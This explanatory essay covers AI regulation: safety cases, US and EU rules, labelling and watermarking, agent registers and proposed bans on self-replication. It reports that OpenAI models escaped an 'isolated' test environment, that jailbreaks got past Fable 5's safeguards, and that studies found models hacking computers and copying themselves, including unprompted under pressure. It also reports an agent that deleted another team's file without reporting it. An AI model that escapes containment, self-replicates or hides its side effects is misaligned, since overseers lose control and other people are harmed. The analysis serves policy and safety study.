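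The rule of three applies to AI agents too. If an agent completes three million test tasks without a catastrophic failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million. But if customers give it 100 million tasks a day, that rate would still allow 100 catastrophes a day. The estimate is also valid only if the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is unlikely when some users are attackers looking for whatever the testers missed.

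### What could take the place of design analysis

Developers train a frontier model on huge amounts of data, which produces billions of numbers that no engineer wrote and nobody can trace to a list of requirements. This leaves no design to analyse, so a developer that applied the aviation software standard to a neural network would fail to meet it almost at once.

Researchers have suggested several substitutes. The simplest is to show that a model can't cause a given harm. If it fails at every task that an attack on a power grid would require, its goals and its users' intentions hardly matter. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and it largely no longer works for hacking by the most advanced models.

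Another approach is to assume that the model may misbehave and restrict what it can reach. The restrictions are ordinary software, such as permissions, network barriers and monitors that can halt a task, and engineers can analyse them much as they analyse hydraulic lines. This seems the most promising substitute for the next few years, but it has the DC-10's weakness, because the same trick may work on both the model and its monitor if the monitor is a copy of the model or learned from similar data. Developers also cannot assume that a barrier will hold. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment that the company had described as "highly isolated", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

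A third group of researchers tries to read a model's internal workings, which would come closest to inspecting a design. Their methods can find some of the concepts and goals a model is using, but can't yet show that it has no dangerous ones. Russell's own research has the longer-term aim of building systems whose good behaviour is mathematically guaranteed. But even a perfect proof would cover only what researchers had managed to define, and "does no serious harm" is very hard to define.

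### Safety cases

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests or analysis. A reviewer can challenge any step. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator doesn't tell operators exactly which equipment to fit, because each platform is different and the operator knows it best. The method therefore suits a technology that changes faster than officials can write detailed rules.

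Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June 2026 about Fable 5, its newest widely available model, although the company did not call it a safety case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) defended the model after the government had objected to it. The main claim was that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. The company supported it with three smaller claims:

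- Most ways of getting around the safeguards (jailbreaks) would unlock only a narrow set of abilities.
- A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, would be very expensive to find.
- Monitoring would quickly detect and stop an attack that succeeded.

As evidence, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks by its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. None had found a universal jailbreak. To support monitoring, the company had started keeping customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

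The argument is better than a bare assurance, partly because Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Monitoring is therefore essential, but the statement gave less evidence for it than for any other part of the argument. It described no trial in which testers broke through and staff stopped them in time. The main claim is also only a comparison with existing models, and matching them proves little if nobody has shown that they are safe enough.

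Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

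Developers have an obvious motive to write the same sort of document, so making them supply the evidence only works if someone independent can check and reject it. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX underestimated the danger of a flight-control feature that could act on one faulty sensor, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a smaller example from medical AI, a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's validation and far worse in hospitals.

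### What the United States requires

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, twelve days after the Singapore panel. It directed officials to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

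Developers can also decline, because the scheme is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It doesn't define what result would make a model too dangerous to release. The scheme gives the government a chance to examine a model but doesn't require the developer to prove that the model is safe.

An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. Even 90 days would be short compared with a drug trial, but the access is partly meant to give defenders time to find and repair weak software before attackers get the same tools, and a month is useful for that.

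Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, but outsiders can't judge whether the tests are demanding, and the public has little reason to trust results it never sees.

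Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control rules that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone.

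Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. A senior government official, however, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The concerns began with a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

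Two weeks later the administration partly lifted the ban and began deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models. OpenAI agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The sudden change of policy quickly drew opposition (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was cleared only for American organisations.

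This episode is some evidence against the chief executive's expectation that governments would stay out until a disaster. An administration hostile to regulation held back Anthropic, a leading developer, for 18 days, although the company knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. But the administration acted through a one-off order rather than a rule. It published no standard that Fable had failed or that Anthropic could have used to prove its case, and a company can't meet a burden of proof without knowing what evidence would count.

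Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is easy to say while objecting to a particular ban, but the company is now on record as supporting a power that could be used against it again.

Members of Congress have proposed two very different versions. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, such as California's. The government would have to find the danger before it could block a model, so the bill stops short of Russell's rule.

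The Ban Superintelligence Act, promoted by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on advanced AI. The department would decide what counts as advanced and have complete access to the laboratories' data centres and software. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, wrote in November that it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill.

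### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to what Russell wants because its duties are compulsory. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have had to document how they built and tested the models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

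The Act sets stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

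Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes close to requiring a safety case. Those that sign it have to decide in advance what level of risk they would accept. Normally by the time they release a model, they also have to send the Commission a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

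The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even so, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. It has to produce the evidence, but if the evidence is weak, it can still sell the model until officials step in. The developer also chooses its own level of acceptable risk, which no aircraft manufacturer may do. The European system resembles American drug law between 1938 and 1962, when a company had to submit its evidence but could sell the drug if nobody objected. The difference is that the Commission can look at the evidence after the release.

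### Singapore's aviation comparison

On 17 September 2026, Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who had presented AI safety as a selling point in May, wrote on LinkedIn that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. She noted that thousands of standards cover how companies build and service aircraft and how they manage airports and airspace. Without these standards, she argued, passengers and crew would not board, and civil aviation would never have grown (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

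Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but Trump rejected the idea. Teo said that safeguards would take time and that "the hard and practical work must begin now", but she did not call for a slowdown.

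Teo's comparison resembles Russell's, but she emphasises the confidence that customers get from a well-run system, while Russell emphasises that the regulator can say no. The measures she listed for Singapore were a testing toolkit for companies, a national institute that evaluates models, and guides to responsible use. These are useful, but none would prevent a developer from releasing a model.

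Singapore may not be able to do much more alone. In aviation, the country where an aircraft is designed takes the main responsibility for certifying it, and other countries check or accept that work. Singapore's regulator doesn't have to repeat all of American officials' work on a Boeing jet. Most leading AI developers are also in the United States, but it issues no such certificate for AI. An aviation-style regime for AI therefore depends mostly on the US government, and a small importer like Singapore can only prepare for it.

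### Objections

Critics can fairly object that there is no agreed measure of AI harm. Reactor meltdowns and airliner crashes are easy to recognise and count, but AI can contribute to fraud, cyberattacks, bad medical decisions and new weapons, which have no common unit. Aviation regulators also had decades of accident records from which to derive their one-in-a-billion target, while AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. For now, a precise target for AI would be mostly invented.

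That is a good argument against one number for all of AI, but a weaker one against Russell's proposal to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence. Governments could begin with a few severe, recognisable outcomes, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, or breaking into outside computers without permission. For decades the FDA has worked without a universal limit on harm by asking for specified evidence and then making a judgement. Such judgements about AI would be rough at first, but developers usually make their own judgement about acceptable risk now when they release a model.

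Cost is another problem. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for approval of one design. An established company can spread such costs over many products, while a new one may run out of money before it sells anything. If AI licensing worked the same way, it could protect the established companies whose power worries supporters of licensing, and those companies could also help write the tests.

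A threshold like the EU's deals with much of this, because a start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model would not need a licence for the model. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for a serious safety review too. But the threshold will need frequent revision. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers will be able to build models as capable as those only the largest can build now, and a fixed threshold will either miss them or cover hundreds of harmless models.

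Refusing approval can also do harm. A regulator who approves a dangerous product gets the blame, but hardly anyone notices the people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market. The reactors that countries did not build after Chernobyl are probably an example. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers, as a current example. They also question drug testing, one of Russell's models. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. The paper calls for researchers to ask how testing could become faster, rather than treat the present system as fixed.

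A sensible approval rule would therefore compare a product with what people would otherwise use. This comparison helps the case for self-driving cars, which replace drivers who crash, but it is less useful for a frontier model whose possible harms fall on people who never chose to use it.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree more fundamentally with the focus on release. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever any one government or company does. They therefore think it is risky to rely on making each model safe or keeping it away from dangerous users, because one failure is enough to cause harm. They argue that society also needs resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. Resilience to hacking, for example, would mean repairing weak software, keeping backups and making sure hospitals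 can work while their computers are down.

Much of the June executive order is a resilience programme. It directed officials to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. Unlike a licence, these measures would help against any attacker, including one using a foreign model that no American regulator had approved.

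But resilience takes time, and how much depends on the threat. A software company can issue a fix in hours, but a small hospital may take months to install it. Vaccines take longer, and no society can recover from the extinction that Russell worries about. Requiring approval before release would give defenders some of the time they need, if it applied to the most capable models and enough countries enforced it. The case for resilience is a good reason not to rely on licensing alone, but a much weaker reason to let a developer release a model before anyone has had time to prepare for its dangers.

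## Labelling AI content, registering agents and banning uncontrolled self-replication

In Singapore, Zhang recommended labels on AI-generated content, a register of AI agents and measures to prevent uncontrolled self-replication. According to Computer Weekly, he thought governments could take such steps immediately. None of the three would require a developer to prove that a model is safe. China and the European Union already require labels by law. Registration of agents is much less developed, and the case for a ban on self-replication rests mainly on statements by scientists.

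### How labels work

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear without special software, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture or a spoken warning at the start of a recording. Anyone can remove it by cropping the picture or trimming the recording.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as which company's model produced a picture and when. If the company adds a digital signature, software can check whether anyone has altered the metadata. But a screenshot of the picture doesn't keep the metadata, and many websites remove it from uploaded files.

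A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In a picture, it consists of pixel changes too slight for people to notice but that a detector can find. It survives a screenshot, and a good one also survives some cropping and compression. Google makes a watermark called SynthID and has partnered with Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and others to promote trust across platforms, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

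A text watermark lies in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among several plausible next words. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that has the key can count the favoured words, which make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

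Suppose 60 percent of the words in a watermarked text come from the favoured half. A 50-word text would then contain 30 favoured words, but an unmarked text of the same length would contain at least that many by chance about one time in ten. The chance of such a false alarm falls to about one in 350 for a 200-word text and to less than one in a billion for 1,000 words. To mark a very short text reliably, the model would have to favour the chosen words much more strongly, which would make the writing worse.

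This is why the drafters of the EU's code of practice on labelling discussed a minimum length with the main developers. They set it at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 words, according to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026). Most social media posts are shorter than that. A dishonest user can also use a model without a watermark to reword a longer text.

Anthropic has announced that future versions of its model Claude will watermark their text. The company says the mark carries no information that could identify a person, an organisation or a chat. This protects users' privacy, but it also means a detector can show only that Claude was probably involved in writing a text, not who asked for it.

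### China's labelling rules

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had released them that March as a set of Measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

Geopolitechs' *China’s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes the kind of harm the rules address. Videos featured the cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, complaining about traffic jams and holiday schedules and using vulgar insults. They drew more than 120 million views, and Lei later said he had been "criticized for eight days".

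China's labelling rules impose duties on almost everyone who handles AI-generated content. The company that generates it must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the metadata, and downloaded files must also carry the visible label. App stores must ask developers whether they offer generative AI and check their labelling, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) also require platforms to verify and preserve the labels. The internet, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting authorities share enforcement, according to Loeb & Loeb.

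The technical demands are modest. An official at the regulator, identified as Yu in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, said the design is based on what most platforms can do and afford. Platforms can use metadata instead of complex watermarks. The metadata records only the latest platform to distribute the content, which saves money but means investigators cannot use it to trace a fake through earlier reposts. Platforms do not have to run detectors, and the system relies partly on users to disclose that they used AI.

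Yu said that the major platforms had complied quickly and that labelling had spread fast. That may be true, but Yu's agency wrote the rules, and a count of labels would not show how much AI-generated content is unlabelled. The rules also let providers omit the visible label in some circumstances, such as when a user asks for content without one, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

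### The European Union's labelling duty

The EU's labelling duty, in Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. It has been in full force for only a few days, because providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Lawmakers added those four months in July so that companies could adapt "without disrupting the market", according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

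The law requires companies that provide AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in all synthetic text, images, audio and video, and to make a detector available. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, recordings or videos. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to make these disclosures.

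The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' tools, as far as is technically feasible. National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce these rules. Fines are capped at the same level as under the rules for general-purpose models (up to 3 percent of turnover for a large company), according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

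Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June. The code combines digitally signed metadata with a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Its 190 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Meta also signed, although it had refused to sign the EU's code on general-purpose models.

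The labelling rules are weakest after someone posts the content. A platform that only distributes other people's content has no labelling duty under the AI Act. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks but cannot require this under Article 50. In October 2025, Washington Post journalists uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance metadata to eight social media platforms, and only one told viewers that the video was not real. The test shows that a label in the original file can fail to reach viewers, but it used a single video and took place before the European duty applied, so it does not establish how often labels are lost.

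China therefore has the better rule for reposting, while Europe asks for more durable marks. A government that wanted labels to survive would need both. Even then, someone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the code that adds the watermark.

Neither law is much evidence against the forecast that Russell attributed to an unnamed chief executive, because requiring labels does not stop anyone from releasing a powerful model.

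### Whether labels change what people believe

People often treat an AI label as a judgement on whether a claim is true, although it shows only how the accompanying image was made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images.

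*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that adults in a large, nationally representative UK sample thought information less accurate when it carried an AI label. The effect showed no statistically significant difference between one-sided and balanced texts.

A warning that content may mislead is more useful against misinformation than a notice of its origin. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but the notice of origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. However, somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading, whereas a generator can mark all its output automatically. China and the EU chose notices of origin, which also keep officials out of disputes about what is true.

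People who admit to using AI are also judged more harshly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. In a separate study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the researchers presented them as AI-generated. This is a good argument for making labels compulsory, since a company that labels voluntarily is trusted less than competitors that don't. The loss of trust also gives people outside the law's reach a reason to remove labels.

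The absence of a label does little to prove that a person made a post. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 posts are AI-generated and that labels survive on half of those 200. Of the 900 posts without a label, 100 are still AI-generated, or one in nine, compared with one in five if there were no labels at all. Those 100 probably include the most harmful posts, because people who mean to deceive have the strongest reason to remove a label.

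More labels would not necessarily help. PPC Land reported Meta's warning that a growing array of labels and disclosures could end up "overwhelming people". Meta would save money if regulators required fewer labels, but its concern is reasonable. People who see a label on every photograph retouched with AI may stop noticing the label on a fake speech by a politician.

Labels can reduce everyday deception, especially by companies and publishers that obey the law. They do almost nothing to prevent the accidents that worry Russell, because an agent can break into a power company's computers without anyone mistaking its writing for a person's. The EU's marking duty doesn't cover source code, web requests or messages between agents, because it is meant to help people recognise AI content they see, hear or read.

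### What a register of agents would record

When an AI agent orders from an online shop, its web request may look like any other. Computer Weekly's account of the panel does not say what Zhang thinks a register of agents should contain. A useful entry would need to include at least the owner who answers for the agent, what the agent has permission to do, a contact who can stop it at any hour, and relevant history, such as earlier incidents or suspensions.

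Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a washing machine for no more than €600. The agent sends the shop its registration number and signs the order with a secret digital key. The shop's software looks up the number and checks the signature against a public key in the register. The register entry shows that a named company operates the agent, that the agent may spend up to €600 and that nobody has suspended it, so the software accepts the order. If a fault makes the agent order 60 machines, the software rejects the order and alerts the contact listed in the register. If the customer later denies having ordered anything, the shop knows which company to ask for the records.

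The signature is essential because without it a thief could easily copy a respectable agent's number. Even with it, the register records only who is responsible for an agent and what the agent may do, not whether it is safe. A shop that treated registration as proof of safety would be making the same mistake as readers who treat an AI label as a judgement on whether the content is true.

Researchers have worked out parts of such a system. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much like identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. They thought identifiers most worthwhile for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin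 South and colleagues suggested extending the protocols people already use to log in to websites, so that an agent would carry proof of who gave it a task and what limits they set.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Tabassi used to work, started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them. Such standards are voluntary, so they would make a register easier to build but would not require anyone to join it.

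The EU does not treat agents as a separate legal category. The AI Act's definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to cover them, according to the Commission's help desk, which Uuk cites. An agent that deals with people must therefore disclose that it is an AI, but this is a much weaker duty than requiring its owner to identify it to every shop and bank.

China has more experience with registering models. According to Acosta in *Governing advanced AI in practice*, Zhang told a United Nations conference on AI in 2025 that the country was working with industry on model registration, testing and release procedures. Registering agents would be a much larger job, and officials could not review each one. The world has perhaps a few dozen frontier models at a time, but one company can start thousands of agents and close them all within hours.

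The practical approach is probably to register the companies that operate agents and each general type of agent they run. Each company would then automatically issue identifiers to its individual agents and keep its own record of what each one did. This would also protect privacy better than a public database of every agent's history, which would show what millions of people had bought, read and asked about. Operators should keep the detailed records private unless an investigator has good reason to see them.

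### Owners who would not register

The obvious weakness of a register is that criminals will not register their agents, because they do not want the police to be able to contact them. An agent that has escaped its developer's control will not register itself either. A register on its own would therefore mostly list people who are not causing harm.

Supporters can reply that services could refuse unregistered agents. If banks, shops and cloud computing companies all required a valid signature, a criminal would have to register, steal a registration or do without those services. This reply is fairly strong for payments, because a small number of banks and card companies handle most of them and already have to know who their customers are. It is weaker for the open web, where millions of sites would each have to install the check and some would rather keep the traffic from unregistered agents.

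A service also has to recognise an agent before it can refuse it, and an agent can pose as a person by using an ordinary web browser and filling in forms at a human pace. To keep such agents out, a site would have to ask visitors to prove they were human, perhaps by showing an official identity document. This would reduce everyone's privacy and exclude people without the right papers. It wouldn't be justified for reading a newspaper, but it may be for opening a bank account or renting a thousand computers.

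Hackers avoid the check by breaking in, which gives the victim no chance to refuse them. Registration would prevent some fraud and make it much easier to trace an honest company's mistakes. It might slow an attack that depended on rented computers or payments. It would do little against a capable attacker with its own computers, which is the case that matters most for a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

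### The history of the proposed ban

Russell called for a ban on self-replication well before the Singapore panel. At the CogX festival in London in September 2023, he said governments should set red lines that no AI system may cross, such as replicating itself or hacking into another person's computer. According to *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023), a system that broke the rule would have to leave the market at once, and its developer would pay a fine of 10 percent of annual revenue. That is more than three times the highest percentage fine under the EU's current rules for labels and general-purpose models.

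Russell thought the threat to a company's survival would make it design systems that could not cross the line. The next month he, Zhang, Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Under the statement, developers should demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines, which is the burden of proof that Russell wants for AI in general, and governments should register models and training runs above a certain size or capability.

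*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang, Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the statement's signatories. Two of the three measures Zhang proposed in Singapore, registration and limits on self-replication, therefore have close precedents in a document he and Russell had signed two years earlier. Their agreement on the panel resulted partly from long cooperation and should not count as two experts reaching the same view independently.

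The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after the discussions. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm, though this did not commit them to anything. The idea has since spread in China. In April 2026, China Daily reported on an AI development initiative that names loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as possible systemic risks.

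Around the time of the Singapore panel or shortly after it, Zhang and Russell also signed the declaration from the latest meeting, in London. The declaration focuses on people who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and mentions loss of control over AI systems as a future challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

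### What tests of self-replication have found

A ban on uncontrolled self-replication would have seemed premature in 2023, when AI systems could do only some of the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported in May that language models can now break into other computers and copy themselves there. It measured whether models could do this when told to try, not whether they would try unprompted, which is much harder to test in a laboratory.

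Earlier experiments had covered parts of both questions. In one, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded in about 70 percent of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target computer. In a 2025 study led by a different Zhang, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, notes that more capable models tend to get further in such tests. A ban on the ability to self-replicate, which the Beijing statement literally asks for, would therefore outlaw some existing models, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

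*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed on the subject pointed in opposite directions. The review covered 19 studies in total. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote.

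That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so the hacking and copying results of May 2026 are a better guide to what models can do now. But one problem it identifies applies to newer models too. The most realistic test would give a model free access to the actual internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues point out that the evidence on the most dangerous abilities may therefore always come from somewhat artificial settings.

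Some developers have given replication less weight. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed it among the ability thresholds that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. A company may have good reasons to rely on other measures of danger, such as general hacking ability, but the change shows why supporters of a ban would not want to leave replication to each developer's own policy.

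### What "uncontrolled" could mean

Zhang asked governments to prevent uncontrolled self-replication, while the Beijing statement would allow copying only with explicit human approval and assistance. Zhang's version is more practical because copying is routine in software. Cloud providers automatically start more copies of a program when a website gets busy, companies back up their systems every night, and an agent with a large task may start several more agents to work on parts of it. Nobody approves each copy, and requiring approval would stop much of the useful work that agents do.

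A ban should also treat an agent copying itself in full, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), as far more serious than an agent copying only its instructions and the software that connects it to tools. A copy without the weights still has to send its requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can cut it off, whereas a full copy can run on any powerful enough machine it finds.

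One way to define uncontrolled self-replication is by the number of copies an agent makes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to keep a service running while testers repeatedly threatened to terminate it. Making some copies was part of the job, so the testers scored excessive copying separately, partly by how often an agent made more than three copies. They found a large gap between being able to replicate and responding correctly under pressure.

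Such a limit works in a test, where the researchers know how many copies the task needs. It would fail as a law, because a bank may have good reason to run 10,000 copies of an agent. A limit on each agent would not cap the total number of agents either. If every agent made three copies of itself and each copy did the same, there would be 88,573 agents after ten rounds without any of them breaking the rule.

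A better definition would depend on who gave permission and who can stop the copies. A company could approve copying in advance by setting a maximum number of copies, a time limit, and a list of computers it has the right to use. Copying would be uncontrolled if it went beyond those limits, or if the company could no longer find every copy and shut it down. This definition would allow the bank's 10,000 agents but prohibit even one copy on a stranger's computer.

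A careless owner might still set no real limit, or might approve copying to computers in a country where no court could order a shutdown, so a regulator would need to require sensible limits as well as obedience to them. Someone would also have to watch for violations. Cloud companies are best placed to do this because they can see when a customer's programs multiply and can switch them off, but they couldn't monitor agents that people run on their own machines.

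Russell's proposed penalty, taking a model off the market and fining its developer, gives the company a strong reason to prevent replication, but it would not retrieve copies that had already spread to other people's computers. If a criminal downloads an open model and deliberately sets it to replicate, the threat of a fine on the developer may make companies more reluctant to publish models but will not deter the criminal. For this danger, governments would have to act before the first serious violation, because enforcing a ban only afterwards might come too late to undo it.

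## Why tests before release are not enough

A regulator that wants to prevent an irreversible harm has to spot the danger beforehand, but Tabassi warned the Singapore panel not to expect too much from tests before release. "The evaluation basis is thin," she said, meaning that current tests do not provide deep or reliable enough evidence. A good benchmark score does not always predict how a system will behave with real users.

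She still wants developers to test before release, but she objects to treating the result as a one-time certificate. Computer Weekly reports that she wanted evidence to keep coming from monitoring, incident reports and observation of systems in the wild "rather than just in the laboratory".

One-time certification works well for a product that stays the same and is used much as it was tested. *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026) gives the example of an IKEA sofa that survived 25,000 jumps in a test, so parents can let their children jump on it without testing it themselves. Teo, a Singaporean minister, wants people who use AI to have the same assurance. But a developer may update an agent's model every few weeks after release, customers connect the agent to new tools, and attackers keep finding new tricks.

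### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

Unlike a chatbot answering test questions, an agent changes its surroundings as it works, and some of what it changes may belong to other people.

Gray Swan, a security startup that tests AI models, has a scenario in which an agent must free up space in a cache, a store of files that several software teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A tester who checked only for free space would have passed the agent. To catch the mistake, the tester has to include the other team's files in the test and check them afterwards, so tests miss side effects that nobody thought of.

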